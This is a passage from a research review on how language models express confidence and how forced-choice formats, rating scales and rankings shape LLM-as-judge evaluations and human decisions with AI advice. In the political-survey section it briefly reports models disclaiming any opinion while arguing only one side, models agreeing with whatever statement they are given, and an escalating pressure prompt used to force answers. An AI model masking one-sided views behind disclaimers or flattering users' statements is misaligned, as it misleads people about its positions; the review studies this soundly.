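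When Cruz and colleagues gave Mixtral 8x7B only two facts about each person, both versions correctly became less confident than they were with more facts, though the tuned version's answers remained much more extreme. Their description of this polarization as occurring regardless of the true uncertainty is therefore slightly too strong.

Most instruction-tuned models were better calibrated when the prompt asked for a numeric probability than when their confidence was read from the token probabilities for "A" or "B". Asking GPT-4o mini for the probability that a person earned more than $50,000 reduced its ECE from 0.24 to 0.05, though its AUROC also fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83. The token probabilities had therefore understated how finely these models could assess a person's income.

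These are old models, but later tests suggest the problem persisted. Moon's comparison of training stages, described earlier, found that preference training also raised token probabilities without improving accuracy. GPT-4o's scaling constant of 4.1 is further evidence of the same problem.

*Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek on cases with known probabilities. When asked to flip a coin, both models answered "heads" all ten times, with a token probability of almost exactly 1, even when the prompt called the coin fair. When told to roll a fair die, GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.92 instead of about 0.17. Yet both models could explain the correct odds in conversation. The study used only five samples per prompt, but the small sample matters less for the coin flip because the token probabilities were so close to 1.

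An extreme token probability is poor evidence that the assessment behind it is extreme, as the coin example shows. A model that has learned to give one definite reply can represent the odds as even and still write "heads" every time. A model that has learned to give the likelier answer may put almost all its probability on "yes" in the burst pipe example, whether the evidence makes that answer 65% or 95% likely.

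### Category-like boundaries between numbers

Activations can have a categorical structure. People hear some continuous changes in speech as a jump from one sound to another, which psychologists call categorical perception. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for a similar effect in how six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters represent numbers.

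He put the numbers from 4 to 20 into ordinary sentences and measured the distance between each pair's activations. If the scale were smooth, this distance would depend only on the difference between the numbers' logarithms. A formula that added a fixed step whenever a pair straddled 10 fitted better in every model, at every layer in the main analysis. The improvement in correlation was small for the step at 10, between 0.02 and 0.09, and much larger for a step at 100, between 0.16 and 0.48.

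The step probably reflects how people write numbers, since 9 has one digit and 10 has two. Cacioli found no comparable step between hot and cold temperatures, which differ in meaning but have the same number of digits. Even at 10 and 100, the best formula added a step to the smooth scale rather than replacing it. The study is therefore evidence that the format of an input can distort a graded quantity, but not that models sort claim files into "burst" and "leak" before they answer. The distortion might, for example, make a repair bill of $1,000 seem further from $999 than it is.

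### Whether "probably" tracks internal confidence

A model could preserve some of its uncertainty in words if it used a word like "probably" for about the same level of confidence each time. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each sentence in an answer, they sampled more answers to the same question and measured the share that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged this share over all sentences containing "probably" to get the model's internal confidence when it used that word. This method allows a model to use words differently from people as long as it is consistent.

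A word's average confidence predicted the confidence of new sentences containing it with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 within the same set of questions. On a different set, the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. If "probably" stood for 70% on trivia questions, it could easily stand for 50% or 90% in a claim file.

For most of the models Liu and Cohan describe in detail, the reliable difference was between hedging and not hedging. Most models ordered the expressions similarly across question sets when sentences with no hedge were included, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68. Without those sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it stayed at about 0.78 for Qwen3-1.7B. For most of these models, a reader therefore learns more from the presence of a hedge than from the choice between "probably" and "possibly".

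### What each instrument establishes

Token probabilities can show that a model distinguished two claim files before it wrote "yes" for both, but they show how likely a burst was in either file only if someone has checked them against known outcomes. Even when these probabilities are close to 1, the model may have made a more moderate assessment earlier in the network. Repeated samples show how often the answer changes between runs, but they don't reveal mistakes the model makes every time. A probe shows that information about correctness or confidence is present, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention such as steering.

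On questions of fact, the evidence suggests that models form a graded assessment that their answers often don't reflect, although the most detailed measurements come from small models. That assessment can still be wrong, as in Gemma, whose confidence was only weakly related to correctness. Almost all these experiments used questions with one right answer or a known outcome, so they offer little evidence about whether a model that calls a nine-day drip "sudden" has first computed how many adjusters would agree.

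## Forced choice, rating scales and rankings in evaluation

An evaluation that accepts only one answer per item can record a verdict that neither the raters nor the model held. A model that calls a nine-day leak "sudden" may have had no better option available, and the same is true of the people whose answers researchers use as the standard when they test a model judge.

### What a single answer leaves out

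Suppose ten people rate a forum comment. Three consider only "toxic" defensible, one considers only "not toxic" defensible, and six would accept either. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They describe it with two distributions. The response-set distribution gives the share of raters who accept each set of labels, here 30% for "toxic" alone, 10% for "not toxic" alone and 60% for both. The forced-choice distribution gives the share who pick each label when they may pick only one.

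The link between the two is how the six raters who accept both labels choose. If f is the share of them who pick "toxic", then

forced-choice share for "toxic" = 0.3 + 0.6 × f

If all six pick "not toxic", the share is 30%, and if all six pick "toxic", it is 90%. The majority label can therefore be either one, although nobody's opinion of the comment has changed. The six may lean toward the more cautious label, or just toward the first button. (With more than two labels, a table of such shares replaces f. Guerdan and colleagues call it the forced-choice translation matrix.)

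The calculation doesn't work in reverse. A 60% share for "toxic" could come from these ten raters, if the six who accept both labels split evenly, or from six raters who accept only "toxic" and four who accept only "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task is fully specified, meaning that it has one option for every possible response set. Here, a "maybe" option would be enough if raters were told to choose it whenever both labels are defensible.

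The useful figure depends on the user. A moderator who wants to hide any comment that could reasonably count as toxic needs to know that 90% of the raters accept "toxic". One who hides a comment only when no other label is defensible needs to know that 30% accept only "toxic". A forced choice gives both moderators the same number, which can fall anywhere between 30% and 90% depending on how raters who accept more than one label tend to choose.

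Developers usually check a model judge by how often it matches the majority label, so a difference in how the judge and the raters choose between two acceptable labels can look like an error. Suppose that raters who accept both labels tend to pick "not toxic", while a judge that accepts both tends to pick "toxic". The judge fails the check even though it agrees completely with the raters about which labels are defensible. A second judge might accept only "toxic" in 30% of its runs and only "not toxic" in the rest. It would exactly match the 30% of raters who pick "toxic" when forced to choose, but would still mislead a moderator who needs to know that 90% of raters accept that label.

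### How the choice of judge changed

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They sampled each model ten times per item to estimate both of its distributions. The models differed widely in how they settled doubtful cases. When they judged whether summaries were fluent, for example, the estimated chance that a model answering "no" would also have accepted "yes" ranged from 10% to 53%.

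The human raters had given only forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of assumed values for the same chance and worked out the response sets that each value implied. They then chose the best judge by various measures of agreement and checked how well it filtered content and estimated how common a property is.

On the toxicity task, the usual forced-choice measure ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first of eight models and Mistral Small seventh. Measured against the modeled response sets, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the human decisions than Mistral Small's. The final version of Guerdan and colleagues' paper covers nine models and puts the largest shortfall in consistency at 31%. On the fluency task, one forced-choice measure favored GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude Sonnet 3.5. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points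 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

The usual method did work on one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where it led to the same choice of judge as selection based on performance in the job itself. Comparing the full distribution of forced answers, instead of just the majority labels, also did nearly as well as using response sets until the assumed chance reached about 20% to 30%.

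Nobody asked the human raters for their response sets, so the experiments show only how far forced-choice validation could go wrong. The comparison also somewhat favors response-set measures, since Guerdan and colleagues define success in both jobs by response sets. They do this because they think the person who uses the judge should decide what happens to a doubtful case. Anyone who would rather leave that decision to the raters has less reason to accept the new ranking of judges.

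### High scores and frequent ties

In many evaluations, a judge scores one response at a time, which allows more than two answers but creates other problems. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) gave 12 model judges 5,000 prompts, each with two responses, one of which GPT-4 had judged better. The judges scored every response ten times at a temperature of 0.7, on scales from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10.

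The scores were high and close together. On the ten-point scale, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene, a specialized judge, gave even the worse responses between 7 and 8 on average. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look good in isolation. The responses may also have actually been good, so high averages alone don't prove that the scores are inflated. Human raters also averaged above the midpoint on two other sets of responses that the paper uses, with 3.8 and 3.5 out of 5.

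The ties are a clearer problem. The paper reports how often each judge scored the better response strictly higher and how often at least as high. The difference between these two rates is the share of ties. The table gives that share for both scales and shows what happened to the other pairs when the scale became finer.

| Judge | Ties, 1–5 scale | Ties, 1–10 scale | Change in pairs ordered as GPT-4 did | Change in pairs ordered the other way |
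|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 43% | 27% | +11 points | +4 points |
| Selene 70B | 44% | 34% | +6 | +3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 62% | 40% | +13 | +9 |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 52% | 44% | +3 | +4 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 69% | 34% | +17 | +18 |
| Average of all 12 judges | 53% | 36% | +9 | +8 |

The finer scale removed about a third of InternLM2.5's ties, but only 53% of the net gain in ordered pairs matched GPT-4's preference. That is hardly better than chance, so the extra distinctions were false precision. For Llama 70B the figure was 72%, so its five-point scores had concealed real distinctions.

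Some ties may also have been correct. The data set names a winner for every pair, so a judge that rightly considers two responses equal can only lose. Repeated scoring doesn't rescue the ratings either, because the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40% to 50%. (One remedy is to average the possible scores by their token probabilities, which Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found consistently better than taking the likeliest score.)

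### Which scale to use

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one group consistently scores higher than the other. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale and 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale.

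Li and colleagues conclude that 0 to 5 works best overall of the three scales. Raters could use fractions on all of them, so the result isn't evidence for fewer categories. If a smaller range were better in itself, 0 to 10 should also have beaten 0 to 100, but it came last. The lead of 0 to 5 over 0 to 100 is small for a sample of 150 items, and three of the six models did no better on 0 to 5.

Their comparison of each model's own scores across the three scales is more informative. After conversion to a common range, these scores agreed almost perfectly for toxic statements, with an average of 0.95. For open-ended chatbot answers, the average was 0.74, and the figure for Mistral-7B was 0.48. Changing the scale therefore matters most when the quality being judged is vague.

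Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that models matched human ratings slightly better when they used finer scales. They tested 240 combinations of ten recent models, four scales, three levels of prompt detail and two tasks, rating how positive and how toxic sentences are. They compared the models' ratings with the average of 10 to 15 human ratings from 1 to 7. The typical error on a single sentence was 0.44 points with the scales from 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, and 0.55 points with those from 1 to 7 and −3 to 3.

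Rounding probably explains about half of that difference. The human averages contain fractions, but the examples in the prompts showed whole numbers on the two coarser scales. If a judge's other errors are roughly normal, rounding its scores to whole numbers would raise an average error of 0.44 to about 0.50. The scale from −3 to 3 also raised toxicity ratings by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think models treat its zero as "neutral" instead of as the middle of a range that starts at "not toxic".

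The typical design differed from the human averages by 0.11 points overall, and only 7% differed by more than 0.3. But changing only the scale could shift a toxicity judge's scores by up to 0.93 points, about 15% of the range, so a score of 4.2 from one study may not be comparable with a 4.2 from another.

Designs can also move a yes-or-no cut-off without reducing accuracy. In a separate test, the same ten models used an answer key to mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect. Accuracy averaged 96.5%. With a short prompt, 81% of the mistakes were wrong answers marked correct, compared with 52% with a long prompt. On 47 ambiguous answers, replacing one model with another changed the verdict 36.5% of the time. The accuracy figure is somewhat inflated, because a vote among the models themselves decided most of the verdicts treated as correct.

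### Agreement among judges

Agreement among several judges does not confirm their verdict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this on 5,003 judgments from seven public benchmarks. The judges were low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. On all seven sets of items with ordered levels, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. For ratings of assistant replies, agreement was 0.66 among the judges but 0.31 with the labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

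Some of this gap comes from the labels. On four of the six sets with several human raters, the judges agreed with the labels more closely than a single rater agreed with the average of the other raters. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that noisy labels or a tendency that all the judges share could produce the pattern.

A set of essays by English learners shows how rounding can create a disagreement between a model and the raters. The researchers turned the raters' average into a label by rounding to the nearest level, with halves rounded up, and 47% of the averages were exactly halfway between two levels. A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, scored the essays 0.46 levels too low against these labels. The gap was 0.23 against the unrounded averages and disappeared when halves were rounded down. The other judges gave lower scores than Decider. None of them put more than 4.2% of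 their judgments in the top two levels, compared with 36% for the labels, so model judges don't always score too high.

The judges also made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 wrong answers about which Jev was most confident and found that the language models repeated 96% of them, when about 50% would be expected if their errors were independent. But of the 72 wrong answers that came from sets with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. Some of these "errors" may therefore have been defensible answers that the label left out. In either case, a second and third judge add little independent evidence.

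### Surveys of models' opinions

Forced choice has an even larger effect on questions that have no correct answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The four answers run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four.

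Röttger and colleagues removed that instruction and tested ten models of the time. Zephyr, both versions of GPT-4 and one version of GPT-3.5 never picked an option, and the most compliant model didn't pick one for about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 replies that picked no option, 63% argued both sides. The test counts these replies as invalid, although a balanced answer can be a considered position.

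Next, the researchers gradually restored the pressure to choose an option, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 then usually complied, while GPT-4 still hardly ever did. Across ten near-identical wordings of the forced-choice question, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions. Its position on the economic and social axes moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. But it never left the "libertarian left" quadrant, so the quadrant was more reliable than the exact coordinates.

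Later work lets models give neutral answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added "Equal Preference" and "Depends" to choices between two values and tested 24 models. When asked about the values in general terms, the models gave neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. The researchers then excluded these answers because ties prevent a complete ranking of the values. Any ranking for the most decisive model is therefore based on about half of its answers, and the least decisive model has no answers left to rank.

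*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) appears to show the reverse, but the two results are compatible. In its tests of social bias, adding a neutral option rarely changed the tilt in a model's answers by more than 5 percentage points. A model that splits 60–40 when forced to choose might pick a neutral option 70% of the time and the two sides 18% and 12% of the time, which is the same 60–40 balance. Forced choice gives the direction of the tilt correctly, but it makes a usually neutral model look as if it takes sides on every question.

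Other studies vary the whole instrument. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave the same models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and proposals from real Swiss referendums, and found them progressive on the questionnaire but centrist on the proposals. The questionnaire scores "yes" as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. Switching from "rather no" to "rather yes" therefore changes a model's score by 50 points, twice as much as switching from "rather yes" to "yes".

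*Framing the Narrative* (2026) pairs a five-point agreement scale with free-text answers, partly because models tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Free text is closer to how people ordinarily use models, but evaluators still have to interpret it. Two of the 12 studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed allowed open answers but then used a classifier to sort them into "agree" and "disagree", so the forced choice still happened at a later step.

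### From pairwise choices to a ranking

Many leaderboards show a judge two models' answers and ask which is better. The simplest ranking sorts the models by the share of comparisons they win. Since models may face different opponents, a common alternative is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the results, and the leaderboard lists the models in order of strength. Both methods produce a complete ranking however weak the evidence is. Both also assume that quality can be measured on a single scale. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, any ranking of the three contradicts at least one of those results. Li and colleagues cite studies that found such cycles in the preferences of model judges.

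Suppose A beats B in 520 of 1,000 comparisons. The standard error of this 52% win rate is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 1000) ≈ 0.016

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 49% to 55%, so the data are consistent with B being slightly better. Under the flat prior used earlier for the drug trials, A still has about a 90% probability of being the better model, so the data are not evidence that the models are equal. The leaderboard converts that probability into first and second place. If the true rate is 52%, an evaluation needs about 4,900 comparisons for an 80% chance that the interval excludes 50%.

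Even this interval is too narrow if the comparisons are not independent, for example because many use the same question. It also doesn't account for the judge's preferences. If a judge prefers long answers, adding comparisons narrows the interval but doesn't remove the effect of that preference.

Ties make forced-choice results harder to interpret. Suppose the judge may declare a tie and does so 600 times, while A wins 220 comparisons and B wins 180. Counting each tie as half a win again gives A 52%, but the interval narrows to about 50% to 54%. If the judge has no preference in those 600 cases, forcing it to choose adds noise by replacing the ties with coin flips.

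Vaugrante and Hagendorff show how unstable such rankings can be. They ranked their ten models by agreement with the human ratings under 12 designs, each a different combination of scale and prompt. Across these designs, five different models came first for sentiment and six for toxicity. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the toxicity designs and ninth in two others. The standard deviation of a model's rank was typically 2.2 places, compared with 2.9 for completely random ranks. They warn that a ranking from a single design may largely reflect the design. Many of the models performed almost equally well, so small changes were enough to reorder them. Averaging the ratings of three judges built on different models cut the deviation from the human ratings by more than a third.

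### The case for forced choice

Forced choice makes evasion harder. Of the unforced replies that Röttger and colleagues sampled and read, 95% said the model could not express an opinion, yet 22% argued for only one side. A researcher who accepted the disclaimers would have missed the one-sided arguments. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* finds that how often models chose the neutral option was almost unrelated to how biased their other answers were, and warns that judging models by their abstentions gives a "deceptive sense of safety".

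Models also differ in how they use neutral options. In *Mind the Gap*, the Llama models mostly kept choosing one side, Gemma-3-4B answered "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time, and Qwen-3-8B favored "Depends". These differences may reflect how readily each model uses a neutral option as much as what it prefers. A forced choice removes this source of variation, but the results then depend on how raters settle doubtful cases.

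Forcing a choice can also reveal weak preferences. In the leaderboard example, suppose the judge would have picked A in 55% of the 600 tied comparisons if ties had not been allowed. A forced choice would give A 550 wins in all, with an interval of about 52% to 58%, and a clear lead. With ties allowed, A stays at 52%. Whether an evaluation should offer a tie therefore depends partly on whether the raters who would use it are truly indifferent.

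There are also practical reasons to use fixed answer formats. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the Political Compass Test misses much of what a free answer would express, but defends it as a consistent and manageable way to make large comparisons. The paper also cites earlier evidence that models lean in the same direction on different political tests. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) uses a two-option format for moral questions to reduce noise, but cautions that the format may encourage simplistic answers.

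Asking human raters for every defensible answer takes more effort and costs more, but evaluators don't have to do it for every item. In experiments by Guerdan and colleagues, 100 items rated in both formats were enough to estimate how raters settle doubtful cases. When the researchers applied that estimate to the remaining forced choices, they selected judges almost as good as those chosen with complete response sets.

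## Experiments with human decision-makers

US intelligence analysts have argued since at least the 1960s about whether to give decision-makers probabilities or words. Those who prefer words fear false precision, and *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes several of them. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", and thinks the analyst is relying on gut feeling either way. The US National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that it used phrases because numbers would imply more rigor than it intended.

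The economist Charles Manski worries about a different fault, which he calls "incredible certitude". He means that analysts present a conclusion as settled when the evidence leaves it in doubt. For example, they might forecast the cost of a new law ten years ahead as a single figure with no range.

False precision and hidden doubt can occur separately. If a model puts the probability that a burst pipe caused the damage at 64.7%, the decimal is false precision, but the clerk can still see that there is about a 35% chance of another cause. "Burst pipe confirmed" has no false decimal, but it hides that doubt completely. The distinction matters because fixing one error can cause the other. An insurer that objects to the decimal can round the figure to "about 65%", which keeps the doubt, or replace it with "yes", which may not.

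Vague words can also leave the reader to guess how much doubt there is. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote in their report to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author expected people to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favorable.

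### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Researchers can partly test whether numerical estimates are too precise by rounding them, because rounding reduces accuracy only if the finer distinctions are real. Friedman and colleagues did this with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, a total of 1,832 volunteers gave probabilities for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date.

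The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its category, using scales with two, three or seven categories. The two-category scale represents verbs such as "we assess", which imply only that a statement is likely. The three-category scale represents low, moderate and high confidence. The seven-category scale represents phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". The researchers tested two versions of this last scale, one with categories of equal width and one that followed official guidelines from 2015, which make the categories at both ends narrow.

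The table shows how much worse the Brier score became on the median question.

| Forecasters | Seven phrases, 2015 guidelines | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

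Rounding hurt the best forecasters most because their finer distinctions were real and their scores were so good to begin with. A forecaster who gives a 2% chance to something that does not happen has a Brier score of 0.0004. Rounding to two categories changes the 2% to 25% and the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as high. A few questions like this raised the superforecasters' average loss with two categories to 562%.

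These results refute the idea that people can tell only "likely" from "unlikely" in world politics, but they are much weaker evidence against a scale of seven phrases. Friedman and colleagues stress that rounding forecasts even to the 2015 scale consistently reduced accuracy, but the average loss across all forecasters was 0.7%, or about 0.001 on the Brier score. The loss also depended on where the categories were placed. Superforecasters lost an average of 40% with seven equal categories but only 6% with the 2015 scale, because its narrow categories at the ends barely changed their most certain forecasts.

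Rounding sometimes improved scores. When ordinary forecasters gave probabilities in the lowest or highest of the seven equal categories, rounding them to the category's midpoint worsened the mean Brier score but slightly improved the median. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both the mean and the median. Some of those forecasts were probably too extreme, so rounding removed some overconfidence as well as detail.

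The researchers also estimated the fewest categories into which each person's forecasts could be rounded without measurably reducing accuracy. The average was about 11 for superforecasters, and the paper's regression gave about four for an otherwise average forecaster outside that group. These estimates depend partly on how many forecasts a person made, because small losses are easier to detect in a larger sample. Working in a team and an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning both raised the number, while education and numeracy made almost no difference among people of similar forecasting skill.

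All this assumes that readers interpret each phrase as its midpoint. Kennedy did not, so forecasts expressed in words probably lose more accuracy in practice than the table suggests. The study also measured only the accuracy of the forecasts, not whether finer numbers would lead to better decisions.

### Numbers for readers and numbers for authors

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments on decision-making by national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. This contradicts the common worry that a number gives a doubtful judgment too much authority and so encourages rash action.

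When the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, however, giving numbers made them more overconfident, especially those whose estimates were least accurate. This effect could not have shown up in the forecasting tournament, because all the participants gave numbers and the researchers rounded them only afterwards. The weakest forecasters in the tournament might therefore have been less overconfident if they had answered in words.

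The two findings are compatible because one concerns people who read numbers and the other concerns people who produce them. Together they suggest that an organization should keep giving decision-makers numbers, but check the past numbers of the people who produce them against outcomes. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser think training may correct these people's bias. The high confidence ratings that audits found in language models are likewise a fault in how the numbers are produced, and don't justify withholding accurate ones.

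### A two-way signal that beat the full score

An accurate probability helps only if the reader uses it well, and sometimes a category works better. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this with 149 loan specialists in the United States who averaged 12 years in the field. Each specialist decided whether to approve each of 50 real loan applications, which listed the loan size, the applicant's age, income and time in their current job, and three credit scores.

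The researchers knew which applicants had repaid on time. Specialists earned 10 cents for each correct decision, whether they approved a good loan or refused a bad one. Both kinds of error therefore cost the same, so the action threshold was 50%.

A risk model trained on data from 300,000 applicants estimated the probability that each applicant would repay. Every specialist handled ten applications in each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they saw only the application, and in another they also saw the model's probability. In the other three, they saw whether the probability was above or below a cut-off.

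| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The probability | 69.8% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

The specialists did 4 percentage points better with the signal that had a cut-off at 50% than with the full probability, and 6 points better than with no AI. The lead over the full probability fell to 2.9 points after the researchers adjusted for differences between the applications. The specialists also decided about three seconds faster per application than they did with the full probability. When the signal's cut-off was 30% or 70%, they did about as well as they did with no AI.

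None of these results is very high, since approving every application would have been right 66% of the time. Approving exactly the applicants whose probability was above 50% would have been right 82% of the time, so the best signal closed about a third of the gap between the result with the full probability and 82%.

### Why less information helped

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that, in their model, a person who combines evidence correctly cannot gain from a coarser signal. The specialists combined it incorrectly by giving considerable weight to their own reading of the application, which added nothing to the prediction because the risk model had already used everything in the application.

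A simplified example shows how a category can correct this. Suppose that half of all applicants repay, that a specialist's reading of one application suggests a 35% chance of repayment, and that the model's figure is 55%. The specialist should approve the loan, because the 55% already takes account of whatever looked worrying. But a specialist who treats the two figures as independent evidence will multiply the odds:

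(0.35/0.65) × (0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.66

Odds of 0.66 correspond to a probability of 40%, so the specialist refuses. Now suppose that the specialist sees only that the figure is above 50%, and that 80% of such applicants repay. The calculation becomes

(0.35/0.65) × (0.80/0.20) ≈ 2.15

which is a probability of 68%, and the specialist approves. The signal groups this applicant with others who have much higher scores, and the stronger message makes up for the weight that the specialist wrongly gives to their own impression.

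The same grouping does harm in other cases. If an applicant has a score of 95% but makes a very poor impression, worth only 15%, a specialist who sees the full score reaches 77% and approves, while one who sees only the signal reaches 41% and refuses. Theory alone could not show whether the signal helps overall, because that depends on how common each kind of case is.

In the experiment, specialists generally followed the 50% signal when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and trusted their own judgment outside that range. Most of the improvement came from approving good applicants they would otherwise have rejected.

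The theory also explains why the position of the cut-off mattered so much. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best cut-off is close to the model score at which someone who saw nothing else would change their decision. This holds if small changes to the cut-off barely affect who follows the signal, and if the people who follow it have impressions typical of the whole group. With a cut-off of 30%, "yes" covers some applicants the lender should refuse, and with a cut-off of 70%, "no" covers some it should approve.

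The 50% signal raised male specialists' accuracy by 9.5 points over no AI, but female specialists' by only 2.6. When the researchers offered a choice of assistance at the end, 69 specialists chose the full probability, 45 a two-way signal and 35 no AI. The researchers estimate from a statistical model, not a further experiment, that choosing the best cut-off for each specialist would add another 2.5 points.

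A chatbot's "yes" rarely meets the conditions that made this signal useful. The designers had a probability based on recorded repayments, knew what each error cost, and used both to choose the cut-off. They also told the specialists the cut-off and how well the model performed. When a chatbot answers "yes" without being asked for a category, the reader usually has none of this information.

The specialists also had no useful information beyond what the model had. In that situation a lender would make more correct decisions by following the score automatically. The signal is most useful where the law or the lender's own rules require a person to decide.

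Friedman and colleagues measured the accuracy of probabilities, whereas Dreyfuss and Hoong measured the decisions of people who misused probabilities, so the loan experiment does not contradict the forecasting study. Rounding calibrated loan scores to two categories would make their Brier score worse too.

### A different result in fact-checking

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) directly challenge the loan result in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked members of the public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false, and paid them for accuracy. Participants could search the web and saw an AI assessment, which was GPT-4o's token probability for "true", adjusted to match the share of statements that were true.

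In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and were right 73.5% of the time. The researchers used the results to predict accuracy under other designs. They expected 67.3% without AI and 73.2% with a three-level signal, which told participants only the average probability for the level (24%, 57% or 81%). A second experiment matched all the predictions to within 1.6 points. When people had to make every decision, the full probability was the best design, but its results did not differ significantly from those of the three-level signal.

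In both experiments, a few well-placed categories could support decisions at least about as well as a full probability, but the results differed on whether categories could do better.

The difference is most likely due to what participants already knew. When the AI gave a statement a probability of 50%, which is uninformative, participants still judged 62% of such statements correctly. They had useful information of their own, which they might have ignored if a signal had pushed them to follow the AI more closely. The loan specialists had no such information. A further calculation by Agarwal and colleagues supports this explanation. They found that a two-way signal would make people follow the AI most often, whether or not it was right.

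*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from theory. It assumes that people count evidence twice when both they and the AI have it. If this overlap is small, people always benefit from the AI's advice. With an intermediate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and the best policy is to withhold it.

The wording may also have mattered. The loan messages began with "Yes" or "No", which sounds like a recommendation. The fact-checking signals were always probabilities, because the researchers wanted to avoid wording effects. Part of the gain in the loan experiment may therefore come from telling specialists "yes" or "no" at the right cut-off rather than from removing detail. A test that gave loan specialists the average probability for each side of the cut-off, without a "yes" or "no", could separate the two effects.

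Participants in the fact-checking experiment also gave the AI too little weight. When it was confident, they would have been right more often if they had just agreed with it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own information. For example, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

The best design let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest. Its predicted accuracy was 75.1%. The researchers estimate that people would add almost nothing to the AI's accuracy on this task if the newer GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o.

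### When a wrong answer replaces "I don't know"

People can also rely on AI too much. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

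In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 6%. In a replication that used stored wrong answers to avoid technical failures, the rates were 44% and 3%.

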